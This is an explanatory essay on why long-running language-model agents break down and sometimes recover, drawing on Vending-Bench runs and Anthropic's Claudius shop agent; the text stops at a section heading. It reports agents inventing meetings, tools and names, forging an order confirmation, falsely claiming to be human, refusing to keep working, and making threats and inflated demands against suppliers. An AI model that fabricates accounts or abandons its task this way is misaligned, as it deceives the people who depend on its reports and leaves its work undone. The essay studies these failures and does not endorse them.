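# Spontaneous recovery of language-model agents from breakdowns

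## How a long-running agent works, and what counts as breakdown and recovery

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an AI agent running a simulated vending machine declared that its business had failed and did no useful work for hundreds of messages. Later in the same run, without anyone intervening, it noticed the date on a delivery email it had seen before, restocked the machine and made some sales.

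A language-model agent consists of a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to it. Many agents stop after finishing one task, but others run for months. The AI Village, a public experiment by the research group AI Digest, has run a group of agents every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own computer, and together they pursue goals such as organising an event or selling merchandise.

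Agents in long runs sometimes break down. They declare a business dead, report crimes that never happened, or repeat one phrase for weeks, and the failure can far outlast the small mistake that triggered it. A few have later returned to sensible work. Why they recovered is mostly unsettled, but knowing would help show whether the breakdown was a lasting defect in the model or a bad stretch of text that the model kept reading and continuing.

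### The loop

Developers call the program around the model a scaffold or a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The scaffold assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the surroundings (such as the current folder) and a person's request.
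2. It sends this text to the model, which reads it as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one after another.
3. If the output contains a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the request and its result to the end of the text.
5. It sends the whole lengthened text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool request.

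A turn is any message in this history, whether from the model, a tool, a person or the scaffold. The model's context is the text it receives when it writes its next turn. Codex resends the entire history on every call, so each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the server doesn't need to store anything between calls. The input therefore includes the agent's earlier statements, along with the instructions and tool results.

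When the model writes a message without requesting a tool, Codex returns control to the user. A scaffold for long unattended runs can't do this. Vending-Bench's scaffold instead sends a fixed reminder, "Continue on your mission by using your tools", and queries the model again. An agent that has given up keeps receiving this reminder until the run ends, which in that test happens after 2,000 messages or at bankruptcy. The AI Village's scaffold gives the model some basic information, the agent's own notes and the latest events, performs the click or command the model chooses, takes a screenshot and queries the model again.

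### What can differ between a broken turn and a sensible one

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. They stay fixed once a company deploys a frontier model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model in a chat does not change its weights, and that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is relying on stored notes. Most agents' weights also stay fixed, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), because continual retraining costs too much. An agent that recovers in the middle of a run has therefore not learned in the way a model learns from training.

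*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with weights θ and context c as drawing its output from a probability distribution π_θ(· | c), so past experience can influence behaviour only through c or θ. Some research systems update θ during deployment, and Mirtaheri and colleagues tested several on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Even in these tests, most of the improvement came from replaying earlier attempts in the context, which raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding the better of two training methods raised it to 51.6%.

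With the weights fixed, a change from nonsense to sense must come from one of a few places. The context may have changed, because new turns entered it or old ones left. The agent may have reread or rewritten its memory notes, meaning text that it saves outside the context and loads again later. The environment may have changed: a parcel arrives, a broken tool starts to work. (Strictly, notes and environment act on the model only by way of the context, but it helps to track them separately because different people and programs control them.)

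Random sampling can also change the outcome. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one, so the same context can lead to different outputs. Mirtaheri and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each task from the same context and weights, and used the share that succeeded to estimate the model's success rate. Long runs magnify such differences. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from the same starting point, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,217.93 on average but only $476 in its worst run, less than the $500 it began with. Some of that spread comes from the simulation, which adds random noise to sales and uses a second model to write the suppliers' emails.

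Finally, the operator may replace the model, which does change the weights. In experiments with frozen models, *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that notes accumulated by one model stayed useful to another. Replacing the model can also change part of the context, as it does in Codex, which keeps separate instructions for different models.

### When the history grows too long

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write, combined, in one call. An agent that works for days will exceed any window. Scaffolds deal with this in three main ways, which differ in what a broken agent can read about its earlier work.

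A sliding window keeps only the latest text. In most of the Vending-Bench runs, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The window keeps recent turns word for word and drops older text regardless of content, so early supplier instructions and early mistakes both disappear. A mistake can disappear while the agent's many later complaints about it remain. To compensate, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent a scratchpad and two searchable stores for notes. But saved notes have no effect until the agent opens them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad that it never retrieved.

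Compaction replaces the long history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) tested what such a summary keeps. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long, and then a 2,783-token summary replaced everything before it. The summary included all three of the tested facts that were central to the task, but none of the three tested details from the appendix tables. This was a single run with six test questions, but the pattern is what one would expect. The default instruction is to record the state of the work, the next steps and what the model has learned, without any requirement to check them. If a model has been writing for hours that a supplier cheated it, the summary may omit the grievance, or may state it as fact without the evidence the model would need to question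 it later.

Some scaffolds use a lighter method, replacing old tool results with a placeholder but keeping everything the model wrote about them. This saves a lot of room, and a coding agent can read a file again if it needs to. But an agent that has misunderstood its situation keeps its conclusions and loses the raw results they were based on.

The third method, which engineers at Anthropic call a context reset, is to start a new session from notes. The scaffold empties the context and gives the new session only a handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The engineers adopted resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction alone did not reduce this tendency enough, but resets did. The tendency had largely disappeared in the next model they used, Opus 4.5. A reset removes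 the tone and momentum of the old session along with its content, but the new session then depends entirely on the handoff.

The AI Village routinely does something similar. After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down what it wants to remember, adds the entry to its existing notes and begins a new session. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes two ways this goes wrong. Agents forget things and repeat work, or they inherit a conclusion without the reasons for it or the doubts about it. A false belief can therefore carry over into a new session. In one game, the agents voted out a colleague after a technical fault. An organiser told them that the fault had been real, but one agent still noted that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform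 issues".

The full record of a run often survives outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes the session log, which holds everything that happened, from the context, which holds whatever the scaffold selected from that log. Using a transcript to explain a recovery therefore requires working out which parts of it the model could still read at the time.

### Breakdown, recovery and relapse

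A breakdown is a lasting state in which an agent acts on false beliefs about its situation, abandons its task or repeats itself without progress. Vending-Bench has examples of all three. One agent threatened a supplier with legal action for weeks over goods that had in fact arrived. Another pronounced its business dead and refused to continue. A third spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which had no effect. The state has to last to count as a breakdown, because agents make mistakes constantly and correct most of them. Many of these failures began when an agent assumed on the morning of a delivery date that the order had already arrived, though it would arrive later that day. This is only an error if the agent tries to stock the machine too early and then waits, but it becomes a breakdown if the agent closes the company over it. Words like "believe" and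 "delusion" here describe what an agent writes and does, not what, if anything, it experiences.

Recovery is a return to useful work on the task, whether or not the agent also gives up its false belief. A shop agent could resume selling while its notes still describe a fraud that never took place. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village came closer to the reverse, giving up its false belief but only partly returning to useful work. It had become convinced that an adversary was operating through its computer. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, other agents talked it out of this in nine minutes, and the correction was still in its notes a week later. It took up the Village's goals again but was no better at them than before, and now blamed its many misclicks on software bugs.

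A recovery is spontaneous if nobody set out to bring it about. That still leaves room for outside influence, so it is useful to grade recoveries by the help the agent received:

- With no help, the agent gets nothing beyond the routine reminders and tool results that it was already getting while broken.
- With incidental information, something new reaches the agent, such as an email or a sales figure, but nobody sent it as a remedy.
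- With deliberate help, a person or another agent tries to end the breakdown by correcting the agent, repairing its computer or changing its notes.

Only the first two grades are spontaneous. Recoveries with deliberate help are useful comparisons because they show what a known intervention can do and how long its effect lasts. The grade describes only what reached the agent, whether or not it worked. For example, Kozobarich recounts how Village agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and, when people told them so, took the correction for gaslighting.

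Grading a recovery takes care even in a project that prefers not to interfere. The AI Village's organisers now send perhaps one to four steering messages a week on top of the opening goal. Until August 2025 any viewer could also write to the agents, so a viewer's message may have contributed to a recovery from that period. An automatic reminder that has gone out unchanged hundreds of times counts as part of an agent's normal environment, but the Village's nudge for idle agents does not, because the organisers introduced it to get them working again.

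A relapse is the return of the same breakdown, or a similar one, after a recovery. Gemini 2.5 Pro's breakdown involving an adversary counts as a similar one. A year earlier, the model had published a plea for help as a "trapped AI", and the organisers had fixed its computer and talked with it until it seemed better. Observers can only detect a relapse if they keep watching after the recovery. A simulation that stops at 2,000 messages can record a recovery near the end, but it can't show whether the recovery would have lasted.

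### Candidate triggers

A trigger is the event that someone proposes as the cause of a recovery. The documented cases and the workings of the loop suggest these:

- Old turns leave the context, so that the model no longer reads the mistake or the despairing text it had been continuing.
- New information arrives that contradicts the agent's false picture, for example a delivery notice or a tool that works after all.
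- A person or another agent sends a message that corrects the agent, calms it or gives it something else to do.
- The agent or someone else rewrites its memory notes, and the false claim drops out or a correction replaces it.
- The operator replaces the model, and the new one carries on from the same notes.

Chance is an alternative to each of these explanations. Because each output is a random draw, an agent that the scaffold queries thousands of times may eventually write a sensible turn without any trigger. That turn then enters the context, and more sensible turns may follow because models tend to continue in the style of their earlier text. In a busy run, some email, message or memory update will nearly always have arrived shortly before the recovery, and it will look like the trigger whether or not it had any effect.

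## A simulated shopkeeper that gave up and then resumed selling

The agent that declared its vending business dead and later resumed selling ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model. Backlund and Petersson tested it in February 2025 along with eight other models, all now old. They published only a handful of messages from the run, which are enough to rule out some explanations of the recovery but not to identify the right one.

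### The task

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench to test how long a model could keep doing a simple job. The agent starts with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, and pays $2 a day for the location. It looks up wholesalers on the web, emails them, and orders by sending product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage room a few days later. The agent writes instructions to a sub-agent for the physical jobs of stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. The sub-agent stands in for a human worker or a robot. Sales depend mainly on price, variety, weekday, season and weather.

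Time in the simulation passes only when the agent uses a tool. Most calls take between five minutes and five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning, when the agent gets a list of sales and any new email. If the agent writes a message without calling a tool, it gets the usual reminder and no time passes, so it pays no fees and receives no parcels or emails.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically took five to ten hours of real time. An agent went bankrupt if it failed to pay its fee for ten days in a row. Its score was its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock valued at the wholesale price. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844.05.

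None of the steps is difficult. The runs that collapsed usually did so on a day when a delivery was due. In the morning, the agent told the sub-agent to stock goods that had not yet arrived, and the sub-agent reported an error. A person would check again in the afternoon or wait for the email announcing the delivery. The agents instead took the error for a system failure, a fraud or the end of the business, and acted on that belief.

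This mistake can become permanent because the clock stops when the agent makes no more tool calls. If the agent gives up immediately, the simulated time stays at morning and the parcel that would prove the agent wrong never arrives.

### From message 245 to message 1081

Flash's run began to go wrong in the usual way. At message 245 it answered the reminder by saying that its business had failed and it could no longer continue the mission. Backlund and Petersson don't print the next 720 or so messages, but they say the agent was no longer giving useful responses. By message 970 it was begging for something to do. It offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine, and asked to be saved from "this existential dread". Two messages later it wondered whether it was just a collection of algorithms in a "digital prison".

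By message 1002 the agent was narrating its own actions in the third person, in brackets. The agent in the story "barely registers the arrival of a new email" and expects another shipping notice about products it can't access. Then "a tiny spark of curiosity" leads it to check the inbox. At message 1081 the narration described the agent rereading an email and noticing that it was dated after the agent's attempt to stock the machine with a command called force_stock_machine(). The goods had arrived later than the agent had assumed. It told the sub-agent to restock, which now worked, and made some sales.

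The agent went back to useful work and gave up the false belief that had stopped it. It is harder to tell how good the recovery was, because Backlund and Petersson do not give the run's final balance or say how long the sales lasted. Flash's five runs ended with an average of $338.08, less than the agent started with, and at least one of them sold nothing.

### What could have set off the recovery

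Some of the possible triggers are easy to dismiss. No person replaced the model or wrote to the agent during the run, and the sub-agent answers only when the main agent calls it. Only the reminder kept coming. If reminders and the agent's replies alternated throughout, the agent had received about 360 reminders between messages 245 and 970, and they hadn't helped. Rewritten memory notes remain a possible trigger, but none of the printed messages shows the agent opening or changing a note, and Backlund and Petersson don't mention notes in their account of the recovery.

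The delivery email is a more serious candidate because it contained the fact that corrected the mistake. The agent had already seen that fact, but at message 1081 it newly connected the email's date to the failed attempt to restock. A fresh email may also have arrived around message 1002, or the agent may have invented it as part of the story. The excerpt shows no tool call there, although Backlund and Petersson label the tool calls in many of their other excerpts. Even if the email was real, another 79 messages passed before the agent noticed the date. So the agent needed the information to recover, but having it was not enough. If the email at message 1002 was invented, or was just the old notice again, the agent recovered without any help.

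Losing old turns from the context may have helped the agent recover, but whether the declaration of failure was among them depends on how long the messages were. The agent declared failure at message 245 and turned to its inbox at message 1002, 757 messages later. The context window held 30,000 tokens, so the declaration had left it by then if those messages averaged more than about 40 tokens each. If they were shorter, the model could still read it.

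The few printed messages suggest that they were shorter. The reminder is about 9 tokens long. The two pleas at 970 and 972 are a little under 50 tokens each, so a plea and a reminder together average less than 30 tokens per message. At that length the window holds over a thousand messages, and the declaration would have stayed in view until about message 1300, well after the recovery. To bring the average up to 40, the agent's own replies would have had to run to about 70 tokens. The story passage at message 1002 is that long, but the pleas thirty messages earlier are not yet in that style. Still, a few long tool results or rambling replies in the unpublished stretch would change the sum, so the published excerpts do not settle the question. (The message numbers also call for some caution, since Backlund and Petersson print one email from another run under two different numbers.)

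The agent kept the belief behind its original declaration, even if the declaration itself was gone. At message 1002 it was still writing about products it couldn't access, and it had probably restated its failure many times by then.

There is also reason to think that remembering helped the agent more than forgetting did. To understand what the date meant, the agent had to compare it with its earlier attempt to stock the machine. It could fetch the email again with a tool, but the attempt was recorded only in its history, or possibly in a note, so some mention of it must still have been readable at message 1081. If every trace of the attempt had been gone, the agent might still have restocked after checking its storage room again, but it could not have used the same reasoning to recover.

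A change in the agent's style of writing shortly before the recovery may also have mattered. The agent had been answering reminders with refusals and laments, and each of these may have made the next more likely. Then it offered to write a screenplay, and thirty messages later it was writing something close to one. Unlike a refusal, a story needs a next event, and a bored character opening an email is an obvious one. The narration may have given the model a different kind of text to continue, which happened to lead back to the inbox. This is a guess, since Backlund and Petersson propose no cause and chance could have produced the same sequence in a single run.

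### The runs that stayed broken

Other agents got the same reminders and never recovered. The best known of them ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average score of any model in the test. After the usual delivery mistake, it also misread the rules and believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when only unpaid fees could do that. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and gave notice of closure. Then it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. Petersson told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that the FBI never replied because the simulation had no way for it to reply.

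At message 391 the agent refused to go on, saying the business was dead and "only crimes are occurring". It answered later reminders with a mock entry in a federal crime database, then a proclamation on behalf of the universe, then a bracketed announcement of silence. The run ended at message 1076 with an empty reply. Like Flash, the agent still had most of its money, received hundreds of reminders, and had drifted into a kind of fiction. At message 411 it listed $476 as "under attack". That is also the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run, so the clock had probably almost stopped by then.

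But Sonnet's fiction contained reasons not to act. In the database entry, each attempt to operate the business counts as a possible crime, so every reminder becomes another reason to refuse. Flash's story had no such rule, and its main character was free to look at the mail. If a change of style did help Flash, the kind of text that the new style led to mattered.

The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, began with the same delivery mistake and a long search for someone who could fix it. The agent then spent its last 1,300 or so messages writing its tool calls as ordinary text. It answered the reminder to use its tools by saying that it was now advancing to the next day. No time passed without a valid tool call, so no email could arrive to break the pattern.

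The context window didn't help either, because an agent that writes very short messages keeps its old text for a long time. The printed exchanges average roughly 15 tokens per message, so 1,300 messages come to about 20,000 tokens. Even at the end of the run, the window may still have held correct tool calls from before the trouble started. The model would then have had examples of the right format, but hundreds of examples of the wrong format would have outnumbered them.

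Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, kept using its tools, so days passed and new email could arrive, but it still did not recover. It had checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that a supplier called Adrian Everett had charged it and sent nothing. It then wrote to the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. In the one-second notice, it called the supplier's response "deliberately evasive" and demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods. By message 1781, after what the agent counted as 124 days, it was demanding $54,520.50. The goods had been delivered long before, and checking its storage again would have ended the dispute.

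This run is strong evidence against the idea that an agent recovers once its original mistake leaves the context. Haiku's printed messages, even abridged, run to well over 100 tokens each, so the entire contents of the window had almost certainly been replaced several times, and the single inventory check was no longer there. The grievance persisted because each new email restated it with the day count and damages updated. The supplier's reply gave the agent new information, but the agent read it as further proof of bad faith.

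Some failures were less dramatic. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent didn't understand how to stock the machine, but it blamed poor sales on the location and began researching permits and arranging meetings about other sites. An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote at message 1729 that it was down to its last few dollars and "hoping for a miracle". It still had about half of its starting money, and could have checked the balance with one tool call.

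Both Sonnet and Haiku dwelt on the daily fee, so it may have caused their panic. Backlund and Petersson tried removing the fee, but only for GPT-4o mini. Sales did not go up, and without a fee to pay, the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

Milder lapses may have been common. In its most profitable run, o3-mini had periods when it only skipped to the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers, and most other models' activity rose and fell similarly. Backlund and Petersson also write that "some runs derail but eventually recover", but they don't say how many, and Flash's is the only such run they print.

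### Did a full memory cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson tested in two ways whether an overfull context causes breakdowns. If it does, clearing the context might end them.

Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each. The agents with longer windows did worse, and they used their note-taking tools about as much as the others. Performance still declined over time with the shortest window. Backlund and Petersson concluded that input length alone could not explain the failures, since all the models in the study accept inputs of at least 100,000 tokens.

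The second test compared the day each model's sales stopped for good with the day its 30,000-token window first filled up. If the growing input were the only problem, performance should fall while the window is filling and then level off.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until window was full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
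| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson take this as further evidence against the memory explanation. On average, Sonnet's agents kept selling for 51 days after the window had filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before it filled.

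However, the low correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row reflects a single run.

A high correlation would not prove much either. Both columns count simulated days, and a model that uses more messages per day fills its window in fewer days and also reaches any later point in its run in fewer days. The two columns would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if the window had no effect. The differences for individual models are more informative. Sonnet's 51 days show that an agent can work well with a full window, and Haiku's early collapse shows that a full window isn't necessary for failure. The three Gemini models that stopped selling within a week of filling their windows might have suffered from losing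 early text, such as supplier details, but these figures are averages over several runs, which may have differed widely.

Neither test measured recovery. Both concern when or how badly agents decline, and the cause of a decline may not be what keeps a breakdown going. The window experiment comes closer, because a shorter window drops a bad stretch of text sooner. If dropping it helps, agents with a 10,000-token window should recover more often or faster. Those agents did do better overall, but the higher average could just as well come from fewer breakdowns or from less clutter to read. Five runs per setting is also a small sample given how much GPT-4o mini's results varied, with only two of its five standard runs ending in a gain.

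The same experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash would have been more informative. With a 10,000-token window, the declaration of failure would have dropped out by message 1002 if messages averaged just over 13 tokens, which they very probably did. With a 60,000-token window, messages would have had to average 79 tokens. Comparing how often agents recovered under the two settings would have tested directly whether losing old text affects recovery.

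### Newer models

Collapses like these seem to have become rare among leading models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs each agent for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, which the company had learned about from running real vending machines, and gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. Backlund told Latent Space that the older models "crashed out earlier", whereas current ones "survive the full year all the time". The company now mostly describes other problems. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), agents invent competing quotes and keep goods they never paid for. Grok 4.3, also a recent model, finished with only $35 on average,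 though the post does not give the reason. The case most like the old false beliefs is from November 2026 and appears in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Claude Fable 5.2 took a supplier's closure for a set-up and customer complaints for exam questions, placed only small orders and came twelfth. But it kept trading, and it was right that it was in a test; it recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper. Final balances averaged over five or six runs would hide an agent that lost a few simulated weeks to a false belief and then recovered, so these scores can't show that such episodes have stopped.

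## Anthropic's shop agent that claimed to be human

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes an agent similar to the one in Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs put in charge of a real shop soon after publishing that benchmark. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. At the end of March it began to describe itself as human. It went back to normal a day or so later, after writing a false explanation of its behaviour into its notes.

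The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and write emails, though its email tool couldn't send real ones. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and also played the wholesalers, without telling the agent.

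Anthropic published part of the agent's standing instructions, which describe it as the owner of a vending machine and give it a name, an email address and a home office, as a human shopkeeper might have. But the instructions also contain the words "You are a digital agent". The model probably received those words with every call, even while it was claiming to be a person.

Backlund told Latent Space that the first version of the project used almost the same code as Vending-Bench, with the simulated parts replaced. If so, Claudius had a sliding window, though neither company gives its length. A single agent also handled every conversation, so a dispute in one Slack thread could influence its replies in the others.

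### 31 March and 1 April 2025

The trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent's tone became annoyed and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's article for The New Yorker, gives more detail on what seems to be the same dispute. Customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone". It said it had also phoned the main office. Backlund replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office. Claudius answered that it distinctly recalled going to the headquarters in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the family's address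 in the cartoon The Simpsons. In Anthropic's version, Claudius said it had gone there to sign the first contract between the two businesses.

The unprofessional employee may have been Backlund. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with both founders, he recalled that Claudius wanted formal business emails and objected to his very short messages. Petersson added that the agent's idea that it was human then spread from this argument to its conversations with customers.

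On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Petersson remembers the agent becoming defensive and insisting that it was a real person. Anthropic writes that Claudius became alarmed by the confusion about its identity and tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

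Claudius then linked its behaviour to April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. According to Petersson, the notes included a transcript of the supposed meeting, and Claudius concluded in them that it should apologise to everyone it had offended. It gave the baffled employees this explanation, apologised to customers and went back to running the shop, no longer claiming to be a person.

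Petersson said the episode lasted "more than, like, 36 hours" and that the behaviour got worse until it suddenly stopped. Thirty-six hours from noon on 31 March is midnight at the end of 1 April, so that length only just fits Anthropic's dates, and Petersson may have rounded up.

The model is unlikely to have been playing an April Fool's prank, although that would be a simpler explanation. Anthropic denies that any part of the episode was a joke. The agent's invention of Sarah the day before and its emails to security also count against a prank. But a prank is hard to exclude, because a server clock set to Coordinated Universal Time would have shown 1 April from 5 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco, and neither company says what date the agent could see.

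### What the corrections and the date did

People corrected Claudius at least three times before it recovered, about Sarah, the phone call and the clothes. The first correction led to a threat and the second to a more elaborate story. After the third, the agent insisted it was human, or panicked, or both. These reactions were unusual. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven office vending machines, the company's agents usually apologise and correct themselves when someone points out a false statement.

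The employees' corrections may still have contributed by leading Claudius to look for an explanation, even though it did not accept the correct one they gave it. Before they objected, Claudius was making delivery arrangements as if nothing were wrong. Afterwards it treated its identity as a problem for the security staff to solve, and the meeting it invented with those same staff solved that problem.

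Claudius had been promising deliveries for 1 April, so the date was hardly new information, but the agent now used it as a familiar excuse for having said absurd things. In the Vending-Bench recovery, the date on the email was evidence that the agent had been wrong about its goods, but here the date gave Claudius no evidence that it was software.

The accounts differ on who thought of this excuse. Anthropic writes that Claudius "eventually realized" what day it was. Petersson says an employee, uncomfortable with the agent's behaviour, had first asked whether it was an April Fool's joke. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* also says the explanation came only after the date was mentioned. However, the article otherwise seems to follow Anthropic's report, so it may not be independent evidence. If Petersson is right, a person suggested the idea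 of a joke, and the agent added the claims about tampering and a meeting.

This makes the recovery hard to grade. The employee's question was incidental information, because the employee was trying to find out what was going on, not to repair the agent. But Backlund and others had already tried to correct Claudius. Strictly, then, it recovered with deliberate help rather than spontaneously, even though that help had visibly failed and nobody suggested the story that ended the episode.

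Little evidence suggests that forgetting triggered the recovery. A sliding window may have dropped the conversation about Sarah by the afternoon of 1 April, but the agent was still making new claims to be human that morning. Afterwards it could still identify whom to apologise to, so some record of its behaviour must have remained in its context or its notes. Neither company mentions replacing the model or restarting the agent. Backlund told Latent Space that this version was difficult to restart, and Petersson said that it "reset itself".

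### The invented meeting

Petersson suspected that the note caused the recovery, though he stressed that he was no expert. He suggested that the invented meeting may have been "the perfect tokens" to neutralise everything before it in the context, because the change was so abrupt.

The note could have worked by giving the model a different pattern to continue. The agent's history contained many messages in which it was a person, and more of the same was an easy continuation. Those messages stayed in the history, but in the note they were explained as the result of tampering. This explanation was attributed to the security staff, whom the agent had been trying to reach. The agent's new task was to apologise, and each apology added another message in which Claudius was an AI agent that had been confused and was now well.

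But the recovery may have begun before the note. An agent that writes "I was modified to believe I was a person" has already stopped writing as a person. The change could have come when the employee asked about a joke, in which case the note was a result of the recovery. The note might still have helped the recovery last, since Claudius could reread it later.

To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to rerun the model many times from the point just after the note, with the note left in place, deleted, or replaced by a true one. If the agent went back to claiming to be human only when the note was missing, the note helped it recover. If a true note worked equally well, the note didn't need to be false to help. Neither company reports trying this.

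Backlund saw the invented meeting as part of the agent's habit of making something up and then looking for a way out of the consequences. The agent once claimed to have made a friend at a conference on international snacks. When employees suggested inviting this friend to speak at the office, it replied that the two had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. When Andon Labs asked for proof of an order that the agent had never placed, the agent wrote a fake confirmation, emailed it to itself and forwarded it to the company.

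On this view, Claudius's habit of inventing encounters produced both the breakdown and the recovery. It invented four in two days: the conversation with Sarah, the phone call, the contract signing and the security meeting. The first three drew it deeper into its dispute, and the fourth happened to give it a reason to apologise. The recovery would then have depended a good deal on luck, because the agent could as easily have invented a meeting at which security confirmed that it was human.

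The lack of a real reply may also have mattered. Claudius presumably never heard from security, since its email tool couldn't send real emails. Instead, it made up a reassuring reply. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI got no answer either, but its messages became more extreme.

Anthropic says it is not entirely clear why the episode occurred or how Claudius recovered. It points out that some of the set-up was deceptive. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Anderson Cooper asked Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, why the agent would think it wore a blazer and tie. Graham said the team was working on such questions, "but we just genuinely don't know". The clothes have since become a stock example of an assistant adopting a human role,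 and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* cites them.

### Back at work with a false history

Claudius could do its job again without correctly understanding what had happened. It stopped believing it was human but, judging by its notes and messages, came to believe that someone had altered it for a prank and that security had told it so.

The new belief did less damage because the daily work didn't depend on it. An agent can still order drinks if it thinks someone once played a joke on it, but one that thinks it has a body will promise deliveries it can't make. If Claudius had later reread its false note that colleagues had secretly modified it, it might have distrusted them or blamed tampering for its next mistake. Neither company says whether anyone corrected the note or whether Claudius read it again.

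Claudius also ran the shop badly when it was operating normally. It agreed at one point to abolish its discount codes but was offering them again within days. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and Lewis-Kraus reports that such sales cut its net worth by 17% on one day in April. When it stopped claiming to be human, it returned to this poor level of performance. Someone following only the shop's finances might not have noticed the breakdown or the recovery.

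Andon Labs' safety report includes another case in which an agent changed its conduct without withdrawing a false claim. An agent running on GPT-5 said it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. Backlund told it he didn't think the tool existed. The agent claimed the tool ran on a separate server and, when he asked for details, gave a name and a list of inputs. He then warned that the company might replace its model or shut it down. The agent replied that it would stop filling carts "to avoid confusion" and send product links instead. This solved the practical problem, but the agent never admitted it had no such tool.

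An agent may not believe such a story even while telling it. Another agent, running on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing team set the shop's prices. When he asked for the members' names, the model noted in its reasoning that it had no names, then gave him four. Anthropic's report includes none of Claudius's reasoning from 1 April, so the security meeting may have been a false memory or a cover story, either of which would have let Claudius return to work.

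Outside prompting sometimes corrected an agent's beliefs as well as its behaviour when the facts were easy to check. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck during a "happy hour" when everything cost a dollar. After someone questioned whether the sale was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had taken about $40 for goods that would cost roughly $493,345. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. The company says that reminders about profit and feasibility often bring its agents back on track. Those agents could compare two sums of money, whereas the only check of similar simplicity available to Claudius was the line in its instructions that called it a digital agent.

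### Whether it happened again

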